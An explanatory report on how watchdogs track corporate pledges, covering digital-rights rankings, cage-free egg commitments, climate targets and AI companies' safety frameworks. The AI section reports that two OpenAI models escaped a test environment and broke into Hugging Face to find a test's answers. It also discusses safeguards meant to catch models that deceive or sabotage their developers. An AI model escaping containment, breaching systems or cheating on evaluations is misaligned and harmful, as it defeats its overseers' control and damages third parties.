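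In 2021, 176 institutional investors managing more than $9.2 trillion signed a statement calling on technology companies to uphold digital rights. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Citing New Evidence of Backsliding by Tech Companies, Investors Reiterate Call* (2025) reports that the alliance coordinated the statement and has used the index, among other sources, in talks with 21 companies. But signing a statement takes little effort, and at some of the largest platforms insiders hold enough voting power to block any resolution.

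Selling shares is a stronger signal. KLP, a Norwegian pension company, sold its shares in e& and Ooredoo around the end of 2023 because of human rights concerns. In the 2026 index, the two made the largest governance gains of any telecom company. But only the timing links the sale to those gains, and foreign shareholders have limited power at Ooredoo because the Qatari government owns most of it.

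At least ten organisations told RDR that they had used the index's data when dealing with governments, companies or the public. One is Access Now, which cites the results in its campaign against internet shutdowns. In New York, researchers adapted the method to study the city's internet providers. Their results helped inform a 2018 bill that would have stopped cable companies from refusing service to customers who did not consent to data collection.

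An adaptation in Albania was followed by less improvement. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network scored the country's telecom operators in 2022 and again in 2024, after two of them had merged. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) reports that the merged company had made slight progress on two privacy indicators, but that neither it nor its competitor disclosed anything about how it handled government demands to restrict content.

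### Higher scores, less about shutdowns

Ten of the 13 digital platforms that Ranking Digital Rights scored in both 2022 and 2025 improved, according to its *Score changes since 2022* (2025). Several scores barely changed. Amazon gained 1.2 points and Meta 0.9, while Apple lost 0.3. Microsoft ranked first with 50%, the same score it had in 2022.

The new leader came first because X had fallen 14.6 points, the largest drop in the index's history, and gone from first place to seventh. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, he took it private and the company eliminated its human rights team. It published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023 and removed many of those it had issued since 2011, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025). Years at the top of the ranking did not protect users from an owner who didn't value that position. Meta and Microsoft retreated less, but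 they too became less open, in their case about whether they assess how targeted advertising affects users' rights.

Nine of 12 telecom companies improved between 2022 and 2026, and the average score rose from 29 to 34, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). Orange gained almost nine points, helped by new policies on advertising. But most of the measurable progress was in governance, and the companies disclosed less about shutdowns and government censorship demands than they had four years earlier.

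Only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor published the number of shutdown demands they received. Ndiwalana notes that no company reported censorship demands that governments made through informal channels. Access Now and its partners recorded 313 shutdowns in 2025, more than in any previous year. The rising average score hid the fact that companies were disclosing less of the information that matters to people who lose internet access during a protest.

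Ooredoo published its first group-wide human rights policy, and its governance score rose by more than 14 points. But the policy doesn't explicitly cover privacy or freedom of expression, and the company still discloses nothing about how it handles demands for censorship or surveillance, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Ooredoo Q.P.S.C*.

Even a high score for handling government demands may be a poor guide to what a company does. MTN came second in 2026 and got a near-perfect score for explaining how it responds to demands for data, although it left Iran out of its figures. MTN (2026) presented the ranking as a sign of its efforts to "embed respect for digital human rights across our operations". Scores based on documents can also miss a company's resistance to government demands. In January 2026 the Iranian authorities removed Irancell's chief executive over delays in carrying out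 a shutdown order, but MTN received no points for those delays.

Telenor, one of the companies more open about shutdowns, gave Myanmar's military government the call logs and location data of suspected opponents after the 2021 coup. It admitted this in response to legal action. Activists say the disclosures led to arrests and executions.

### Why companies near the bottom gained more

In the latest editions, low-ranked companies have generally improved more than the leaders. Older scores on RDR's report cards show that this pattern is fairly recent.

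| Score (%) | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | 33 | 41 | 57 | 49 | 57 | 57 |
| MTN | 15 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 34 | 42 |
| e& (Etisalat) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 21 |
| Ooredoo | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Between 2017 and 2019 Telefónica gained 24 points, while the other three companies gained one point between them. Since 2022 the others have started to catch up, gaining between five and eight points each while Telefónica has gained none.

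This is partly because the remaining changes are harder to make. A company that has published almost nothing can gain points by describing which board committee oversees privacy. Telefónica already has most of those points, scoring 80% for governance, but it scores only 39% for freedom of expression. To gain more points there, it would often have to disclose how it enforces its own rules or what governments ask it to do.

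Some new pressure probably led Ooredoo to improve when it did. Easy changes can't explain the timing, because they were just as available to the company in 2017. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since Ooredoo was at or near the bottom in every edition before it rose steadily. RDR suggests that the telecom companies were responding to a 2023 European Union directive on sustainability reporting. The directive emphasises board oversight and risk management, which are among the areas where disclosure improved most, and multinationals outside Europe have used it as a benchmark.

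*Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency* (Zhang, 2025) gives a similar explanation for the rise in governance scores at Alibaba (21 points), Tencent (nearly 15) and Baidu (11). The Chinese government had cracked down on the industry, and foreign investors were losing confidence. After the rating agency Sustainalytics downgraded Tencent in 2022, dozens of funds sold more than $1 billion of its shares. Alibaba and Baidu also gave RDR feedback on their evaluations for the first time. The index may have had its main effect by giving these companies a list of things to fix when they already had another reason to look better.

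Companies also made large gains by publishing their first transparency reports, so governance statements weren't the only way to catch up. Zhang's *Who made the biggest gains* reports that MTN rose 11 points in the 2022 edition and the Mexican company América Móvil rose eight. Both had recently become the first companies in their regions to publish a transparency report.

The top-ranked companies may also have had less to fear from the ranking. Telefónica publicised its first place in January 2026, although by then it had stopped using a specialist firm to assess its effects on human rights and had dropped its global commitment to treat all internet traffic equally. RDR found that Telefónica's disclosure had declined overall, but the company's score stayed at 57% because RDR had rescored several elements. RDR explains this in a footnote to the report card, which many readers of the ranking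 will not see.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's stars

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, scored companies much more simply in *Who Has Your Back?*, a series of reports that began in 2011. It gave companies a star for each of a few practices, such as demanding a warrant before handing over message content, telling users about government demands and publishing a transparency report. Tarn's report would probably have earned a full star, while RDR would give it 40%.

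An executive can quickly understand a missing star, and a company can realistically earn them all. Apple went from one star out of six in 2013 to all six in 2014, but the stars weren't the only pressure on it. In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had begun to reveal how American agencies obtained data from technology companies, which gave Apple and its competitors a strong new reason to show that they resisted.

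But stars soon stop distinguishing between companies. By 2014 several others also had full marks, although some companies' transparency reports could be much more detailed than others. The foundation responded in 2015 by combining several of the old practices into one star and adding harder tests, including whether a company disclosed how long it kept data. This gave the leaders new standards to meet, but like RDR's new indicators in 2020, it made scores from different years hard to compare. RDR's method detects partial improvements and quiet retreats better. If a watchdog is willing to retire old stars, they are probably the better choice for making one specific practice normal.

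### Who pays for the ranking

RDR's detailed method requires paid researchers who can read policies in many languages. RDR began at New America, an American think tank. RDR's own list of its 2022 funders consists mostly of foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Open Society, but also includes a bureau of the US State Department. Government money is an awkward source of funding for a group that judges how companies respond to governments, but because RDR publishes its method, outsiders can check whether it treats American companies leniently.

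A host organisation can also affect the results. After RDR moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance in 2024, it dropped Yahoo from the index because the company's private-equity ownership didn't fit the alliance's selection criteria. Yahoo had been one of the better performers.

*RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, the April 2026 statement by Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) on becoming independent, describes funding cuts across the field since early 2025 and pressure on watchdogs to accept corporate money and lower their standards. RDR says it will resist that pressure. It acknowledges that organisations like itself have "structural and strategic limitations" and rules out helping companies with "transparency washing", which means using disclosure to look more accountable than they are. The statement doesn't identify any scoring rule that needs to change.

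RDR plans a programme on generative AI and short investigations of companies it hasn't covered before, including surveillance, streaming and gaming firms. These could uncover conduct that annual report cards miss, but they will draw on the same small staff as the index. Without the index's repeated scoring, RDR couldn't have shown that telecom companies now disclose less about shutdowns than they did in 2022.

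## Following dated pledges to their deadlines

Ranking Digital Rights has marked some telephone companies down for years, but those companies had never set a deadline. Many other corporate promises come with a date. According to Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, more than 2,750 companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and over 1,000 such pledges fell due in 2025.

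A tracker of dated pledges has to check whether each company kept its promise by the date it chose. This is easier in some ways than grading a privacy policy, but companies often make these promises five or ten years ahead. By the deadline, the executives who signed may have left and the web page with the pledge may be gone.

### The tracker's routine

The tracker first records the exact wording and date of each pledge and saves a copy of the page. The wording matters because small qualifications can greatly narrow a pledge. The catering company Aramark promised in 2017 to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025, but its promise covers only "controlled spend" and leaves out eggs used as ingredients. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, gives these details in a table listing ten international companies' original pledges, any changes since, and the latest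 figures for the West and for Asia. It also includes an example of why saved copies are useful. The restaurant group Inspire Brands wrote in its 2022 report that every one of its brands serving eggs had "committed globally" to going cage-free by 2025, but its current website no longer states that goal.

Next, the watchdog asks for progress figures while there is still time to act on them. In 2023, Compassion in World Farming, which runs EggTrack, asked companies to publish or update their cage-free percentage by 31 July, and it used only figures that companies had made public. The watchdog also has to check what a percentage includes. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels are "aligned" with its egg commitment, but according to LiveNews.co.nz, this includes hotels that serve no eggs.

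When the date passes, the tracker sorts the pledges into "met", "missed", "dropped" and "not reported", and publishes the result promptly. If a company has moved its deadline, the tracker should still record the original one as missed and list the new date beside it. Otherwise the company could avoid ever missing a deadline by moving it every few years.

A separate "not reported" category matters because companies that publish nothing can badly distort the fulfilment rate. Suppose 60 hotel chains promised to use only cage-free eggs by the end of 2025. In January 2026 the tracker finds that 24 report meeting the deadline, 8 admit falling short, 8 have withdrawn the promise and 20 have published nothing.

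| Companies counted | Calculation | Fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that reported a result | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| All except those that withdrew | 24 of 52 | 46% |
| Every company that promised | 24 of 60 | 40% |

Using the 75% figure rewards companies for not reporting poor results. If four of the eight chains that fell short stop reporting the next year, the figure rises to 24 of 28, or 86%, even though no hotel has changed the eggs it buys. The 40% figure stays the same.

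The true rate is between 40% and 73%, depending on how many of the 20 silent chains kept the promise. The tracker can still reasonably put the lower figure in the headline, because a chain that has kept the promise has a strong reason to announce it.

In 2023 EggTrack followed 88 global pledges, but companies reported on only 56% of them. The reported pledges were on average 64% of the way to cage-free. The average for all 88 could therefore have been anywhere from about 36%, if companies had made no progress on the rest, to about 80%, if they had fulfilled them all. In its own comparison of supermarkets, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy cautiously assumed that retailers that did not report sold no cage-free eggs.

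### Cage-free eggs after the 2025 deadline

In July 2025, the Open Wing Alliance, a network of 95 animal welfare groups, found that companies had fulfilled 92% of pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89% in its previous report. Sarfas, writing for The Humane League, a member of the alliance, thought this record was a good sign for the pledges due in 2025.

Companies' record on older pledges, most of which they had kept, turned out to be a poor guide to later ones. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, which used data from the pledge database Chicken Watch. That total includes the older pledges, so the rate for pledges due in 2025 itself must have been lower.

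In the latest EggTrack, which concentrates on large and influential companies, companies had fulfilled 198 of the 415 pledges with a 2025 deadline (48%), according to the trade magazine British Baker. Of the 217 unmet pledges, about 29%, or roughly 63, were at least three-quarters complete. The other 154 or so were further behind or had no progress figure.

EggTrack also reports an average transition of 85%, up from 75% in 2023 and much higher than the 48% fulfilment rate. Both figures can be true because a company that is 95% cage-free counts as 95% in the average but has still missed its pledge. The average is more relevant to hens' welfare, and the fulfilment rate to trust in companies' promises. Neither measure is complete. The average leaves out companies that don't report, and part of its rise may come from a change in the companies covered, since the latest EggTrack covers 852 pledges,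 compared with 715 in 2023.

Company totals can also hide slow progress on the eggs that are hardest to replace. Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked* reports that Sodexo's British and Irish business buys 99% of its shell eggs from cage-free farms, but only 59% of its egg products, such as liquid and dried egg. Totals can hide regional differences too. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%. Asian campaigners have asked companies to publish their progress market by market for this reason.

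The 92% figure drew two criticisms when Betts announced it on an online forum. One reader pointed out that counting pledges treats a café chain and a giant supermarket alike, so the figure would overstate progress if the biggest egg buyers were the slowest. The other criticism was that the alliance had counted pledges due by the end of 2023 in April 2024, but those due by the end of 2024 in July 2025, which gave the second group three more months to finish late. The alliance replied that a large investigation had delayed its report, and that the rate would have risen even with April data. That answers the suspicion that the extra time produced the rise, but the figure still combines companies that were on time with companies that were late. A tracker could avoid this by publishing one count on the deadline and another a year later.

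Some of the missed deadlines were unrealistic from the start. Faunalytics says companies often chose a date because campaigners pressed for it or everyone else had chosen it. American restaurants and convenience stores that fulfilled their pledges took 6.57 years on average. Puratos, a supplier to bakeries, promised in 2020 to be fully cage-free worldwide by the end of 2025 but had reached only 35%. It blamed bird flu, regional shortages and customers who would not pay more, and it set a new date of 2030 for every market except South America. Puratos missed its pledge, but it published its progress, its reasons and a new date. A tracker that gave it the same mark as a company that had deleted its pledge would discourage others from being as open.

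Many companies have changed their pledges instead of fulfilling them. EggTrack found that companies had pushed back 61 deadlines, removed the date from 29 more pledges and withdrawn another 50. Together these are about 16% of the pledges it follows. Only 21 of the 61 postponed pledges came with a revised timeline for full compliance.

### From the tracker to a campaign

The Humane League, an American animal welfare group, tracks companies and campaigns against them. In a September 2026 report on US food manufacturers, it put Hershey, Danone and others in a "Hall of Fame" for completing their cage-free pledges. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) lists the group's findings on the companies in its "Hall of Shame". Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had removed their policies, stopped reporting and missed the 2025 deadline. HP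 Hood had removed its policy and was not reporting. Ruiz Foods had a policy of unclear scope, did not report and missed the deadline.

The group then turned those four entries into a public campaign. The Humane League's *THESE HOUSEHOLD BRANDS BROKE THEIR WORD* names products that shoppers would recognise, such as Tastykake, and lets visitors send a message to the companies' decision-makers. Another page, *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, targets Unilever, Aldi Süd, Norwegian Cruise Line and three other companies that had removed deadlines or stopped disclosing progress. The group asks them to reinstate their commitments and publish a clear timeline. Both campaigns are too recent to judge by their results.

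Campaigners don't need a tracker to attack one brand. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* points out that Kroger, a large American supermarket chain, failed to keep its promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025. In *Kroger sells eggs from extreme confinement* (Cervini, 2026), another campaign group, Animal Equality, also demands that Kroger act. Anyone who had kept a copy of the pledge and visited a shop could have started that campaign.

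A tracker helps campaigners choose a target and answer its excuses. Nobody would notice HP Hood removing its policy unless somebody kept a list of old policies and checked it. The list also lets campaigners compare companies. Marriott reports that 59% of its spending on eggs at the hotels it manages in Greater China was cage-free in 2025, while IHG reports that none of its hotels there were aligned with its commitment. IHG will find it hard to argue that cage-free eggs are unavailable in China. According to The Humane League, staff at the Open Wing Alliance's member groups use the alliance's reports this way in meetings with companies.

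A tracker also gives companies a reason to fulfil their pledges, because monitoring continues after the campaign has moved on and the tracker publicly records when a company has kept its word. A campaign against one brand offers other brands only the hope of not being targeted next.

In one survey that Faunalytics describes, 56% of egg buyers did not know whether their grocery store had made a cage-free promise. In another, 46% of customers of a large American grocery chain said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if their store broke one. People overstate in surveys what they would do, and in a separate study 55% of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs. But keeping the promise often costs companies little. An egg producer told British Baker that paying 20% more for eggs might raise the cost of making a premium cake by only a few per cent.

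When the same office runs both the tracker and the campaign, the campaign may claim more than the data support. The page about Unilever and the other five companies says the vast majority of global food brands have eliminated cages or are actively meeting their targets. That is hard to reconcile with EggTrack, in which more than half of the pledges due in 2025 remain unmet.

Nobody has shown how much the tracking itself adds, and the best evidence is about the pledges. A study of 44 countries over 13 years found that each new corporate pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens outside cages, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges, after controlling for cage-free laws. Companies may be more willing to make pledges in countries where farmers are already changing, so the shift away from cages may have caused some of the pledges. Laws also explain part of the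 overall trend, since the European Union banned barren battery cages from 2012 and ten American states restrict cages or the sale of eggs from them. Faunalytics suggests a shared database of which companies campaigners approached, when, and how. Adding the dates on which trackers contacted each company would let researchers test whether a reminder before the deadline makes a company more likely to meet it.

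### Climate targets that disappeared

Few people check whether companies meet their climate targets. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (9%) failed, and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared without a reported outcome. Counting only the companies with a known outcome would raise the success rate from 61% to 88%.

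The researchers found no significant change in share prices, the tone of press coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals on the environment after companies missed their targets. Announcing the targets, however, had earned companies better coverage and better ratings. A company could therefore benefit from a pledge years before the deadline and face no noticeable penalty for missing it.

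The study may have missed small reactions, because only 88 companies openly failed. Investors and reporters may not have known about the failures, in which case a tracker that published them on the day could help a great deal. Or they may have known and not cared, perhaps because they had never taken the targets seriously, and then a tracker would do much less good. The researchers stress low awareness, and the 320 vanished targets support that explanation, since nobody can react to a result that a company has not published.

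Newer targets are harder to follow because many promise "net zero" emissions by as late as 2050. Their exact wording matters too. The *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2022*, by the research group NewClimate Institute and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, estimated that the pledges of 25 large companies together amounted to a cut of about 40% in their emissions, not the 100% that "net zero" suggests. Some pledges left out most of the emissions from suppliers and customers, or relied on paying for reductions elsewhere. A tracker that recorded only the headline and the year would eventually mark such a pledge "met" for a much smaller cut than the public expected. Until 2050, trackers can check only interim targets, so a company that sets none effectively postpones any verdict for decades.

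In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of big manufacturers and retailers, adopted a goal of zero net deforestation by 2020, which its members did not reach. A tracker that followed only such pledges would miss companies that never made one. Forest 500, run by the non-profit Global Canopy, avoids this by listing the companies with the most influence over trade in products such as beef, soy and palm oil, whether or not they have made a pledge. Its 2023 report found that 201 of the 500 companies, or 40%, had no deforestation policy.

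### The Seoul pledge on safety frameworks

The 16 AI companies that signed the Seoul pledge had to publish their safety frameworks by the summit in France, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The pledge text preserved by AGORA also listed what each framework had to contain, so a tracker could check whether each company had published a framework and whether it covered what the company had promised.

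The Midas Project, a small American non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, set up a tracker for the pledge. At least nine of the 16 companies published on time: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, so signing committed them to little that was new. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. Publication so close to the deadline is fairly good evidence that the date influenced them. It is much weaker evidence that the tracker did, because the companies were also about to face governments and competitors in Paris.

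Elon Musk's company xAI also published a document on time, but it was a draft. It applied to unspecified future models and didn't explain how xAI would identify and put in place protections against the risks it described, an explanation the Seoul text explicitly required. xAI promised in the draft to publish a revised version within three months, but missed that deadline in May, as the Midas Project pointed out. It published the fuller framework in August, six months after the summit.

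None of the four labels fits the draft well, but the best entry is probably "partly met", with the missing parts listed and the May date logged as a new pledge. "Met" would let any company satisfy the pledge with a placeholder, while "missed" would treat xAI the same as companies that published nothing. The new pledge is the more useful entry because it gave the Midas Project an exact day to ask again.

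It is less clear that the reminder produced the August framework. In July 2025 xAI agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also calls for a written framework. That would have given the company a strong reason to finish the document even if nobody had tracked the Seoul pledge.

Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had no framework in the summer of 2026. Neither company seems to have faced many consequences for being more than a year late, apart from a bad grade on the AI Safety Index.

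### Auditors by 31 December

In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no deadlines. On 3 December, they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines for the commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

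A tracker could start on this pledge immediately by saving the White House's statement, which appeared on a government account on the social network X, and then writing to each company with specific questions.

| Date | What the companies agreed to | What a tracker could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads the team, and whether it existed before December |
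| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, the date of the contract and what it covers |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A link to the announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, or a summary with the date they took effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee met, and on what day |

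With six companies and five commitments, the tracker would have 30 entries, 18 of them due at the end of December. The companies have to announce only the roadmap, so they could keep the other promises without telling the public. Many entries will therefore probably read "not reported" unless whoever runs the tracker asks the companies early.

The companies promised to hire an auditor, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for a narrow review that takes three years. The board review pledge is weaker still, because the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet. A company whose committee doesn't meet in January has not clearly broken a promise,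 so the tracker should report only that no meeting took place.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A tracker can check whether each roadmap addresses that risk and gives dates for doing so. It could also publish its opinion on whether an audit is broad enough or an auditor independent enough, as long as it keeps that opinion separate from the record of what the companies promised.

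Some of these companies have had safety teams for years, so the tracker also needs a baseline from early December. If a company has hired nobody new but has extended an old contract, the entry should note that. The tracker should list any company that hasn't answered by 1 January as "not reported" and still count it among the six.

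## Checking conduct against a written policy: AI safety frameworks

Most promises in a safety framework apply once a model crosses a danger threshold. To check one, a watchdog has to find out whether a model crossed the threshold and whether the company added the promised protections, and the company holds most of the evidence of both. A promise with a deadline, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December, is easier to check because the watchdog needs only the auditor's name and the date of the contract.

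Scoring an AI safety framework is much easier than scoring a company's conduct under it. Researchers can check the text when they disagree about what it says, such as whether it names the person who can stop a release. They have no such record to consult when they disagree about whether staff monitored a model properly before using it themselves.

### What outsiders can see

The most useful evidence is usually the safety report that a company publishes with a new model, called a system card or model card. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to publishing what it tested, the results for each category of danger and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise this information. Admissions in such a report are strong evidence, more so than reassurances, because a company has little reason to invent a failing.

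When a model's safety report is missing, a watchdog can use the release date to show that the report is late. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later. The campaign group PauseAI included these dates in its timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, along with Google's explanation to another news site that the release was "experimental". A reader can't tell from these dates whether Google did the tests.

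Companies also advertise their models' test scores, so a watchdog can spot a sudden jump in ability. Old versions of a framework show what the company promised at the time. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection is a good example of how to keep such records, since its software checks 56 sets of terms from 12 AI services twice a day.

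Staff can describe things that no published document covers, but they may lose a lot by speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

Without such help, outsiders can't see the tests a company leaves out of its report, the arguments before a release, or what staff do with unreleased models. They often can't even tell which model a product uses.

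The Midas Project, the non-profit that tracked the Seoul pledge, collects evidence of changes to AI companies' safety policies, and of alleged violations of them, on a dashboard called Watchtower. The group also campaigns and lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its aims, so it isn't neutral. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of three disputes, each of which can be partly checked against the company's own documents.

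### OpenAI and the condition in the next column

OpenAI's framework has a table of danger thresholds that lists abilities, the harm each could lead to, and the protections OpenAI will require. For a model with "High" cybersecurity ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, so these safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives OpenAI's staff or sabotages their work.

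The column on harm contains a further condition that the last column lacks. According to the harm column, models able to get around OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it had passed the thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests and OpenAI couldn't rule it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it more definitely as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

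OpenAI also disclosed that it reviewed its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It accepted that this could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the safeguards report its framework calls for. The two sides therefore agreed on the main facts but disagreed about whether the clause applied.

The Midas Project said that the High rating alone triggered the requirement. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks alone. The group argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, who read the documents and found them unambiguous.

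OpenAI replied that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and would make this explicit in future versions. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts.

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. It requires staff to work out how harm could plausibly happen before choosing safeguards, and the harm in this case involves autonomy. A second table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy is rated High in any category, which might seem unnecessary if a High cybersecurity rating were enough to require those safeguards. But the second table also covers biology, where the first requires no misalignment safeguards, so it would still have a purpose under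 the Midas Project's reading.

Another part of the framework counts more heavily against OpenAI. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims the company can use to show that a misaligned model would be safe. OpenAI could therefore have cited the model's lack of autonomy in the safeguards report, with evidence, but not as a reason to skip the report.

An outside reading from before the dispute also favours the Midas Project. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, followed by the word "probably". This is better evidence than anything written in February 2026, because nobody yet had a side to defend. However, the "probably" suggests that OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity.

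The evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that the model completed none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios and couldn't keep its reasoning coherent between stages. But a US government centre saw it make progress on hard security tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote of "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability. It had rated the model High on cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that rating out, but it treated the lack of clear evidence on autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

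The Midas Project probably has the better reading of the clause. It has much less evidence that releasing the model was dangerous.

### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI's defence became harder to use five months later. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two newer models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown security flaw and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, the models worked alone for days. That is hard to reconcile with a lack of long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. The incident is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, since these were later and more capable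 models.

It also started an argument over a second clause. If a model reaches "Critical" cybersecurity ability, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

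Johnston thought the models had crossed the Critical threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws they used might not cover "all severity levels". That concession affects only the first route to Critical. The second route depends on whether the attack strategy was new and whether Hugging Face counts as well defended, and the framework doesn't settle either question. OpenAI didn't tell Fortune whether the models were Critical. It promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

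In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Pausing one run is a narrower step than halting development, but it is still costly, and the breach explains it much better than any watchdog's complaint does.

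### Google and a "material" improvement

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company assesses the risks of a new frontier model when it first releases it, and again when a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The clause on repeat assessments is disputed, and it sets no numerical threshold for a "material" increase.

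On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. In the announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google advertised a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the model whose safety results Google had already published, had scored 31.1%. *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* explains how Google calculated the new performance scores, but Google published no new safety report with the release.

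The Midas Project thought such a large gain was plainly material and asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of Google's next model, reports that Google corrected its first statement. Google maintained that the gain didn't trigger the framework but said it would share the extra results shortly.

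A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

The inference is reasonable, but it rests on timing and a corrected statement. The jump in scores is also less dramatic than it looks, because it compares a slow reasoning mode with a standard model. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. The clause requires Google to assess the risks but doesn't mention publishing the assessment. If Google ran the extra tests before the launch, it may have done what the clause requires, even though it denied having that duty. The evidence supports a complaint about late and confusing disclosure better than a claim that Google skipped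 the assessment.

The case against OpenAI was stronger partly because OpenAI had described its own shortcomings in detail. Calvin, who had asked publicly whether he'd missed a safety report for Deep Think, complained that this rewards companies for staying silent.

Google published a new version of its framework on 17 April 2026, two months after the dispute. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, the new framework explains more clearly when and how Google reassesses new versions of a model, which was the subject of the dispute. But Google had other reasons to revise the text, including new legal duties in California and Europe.

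### xAI and the 50% limit

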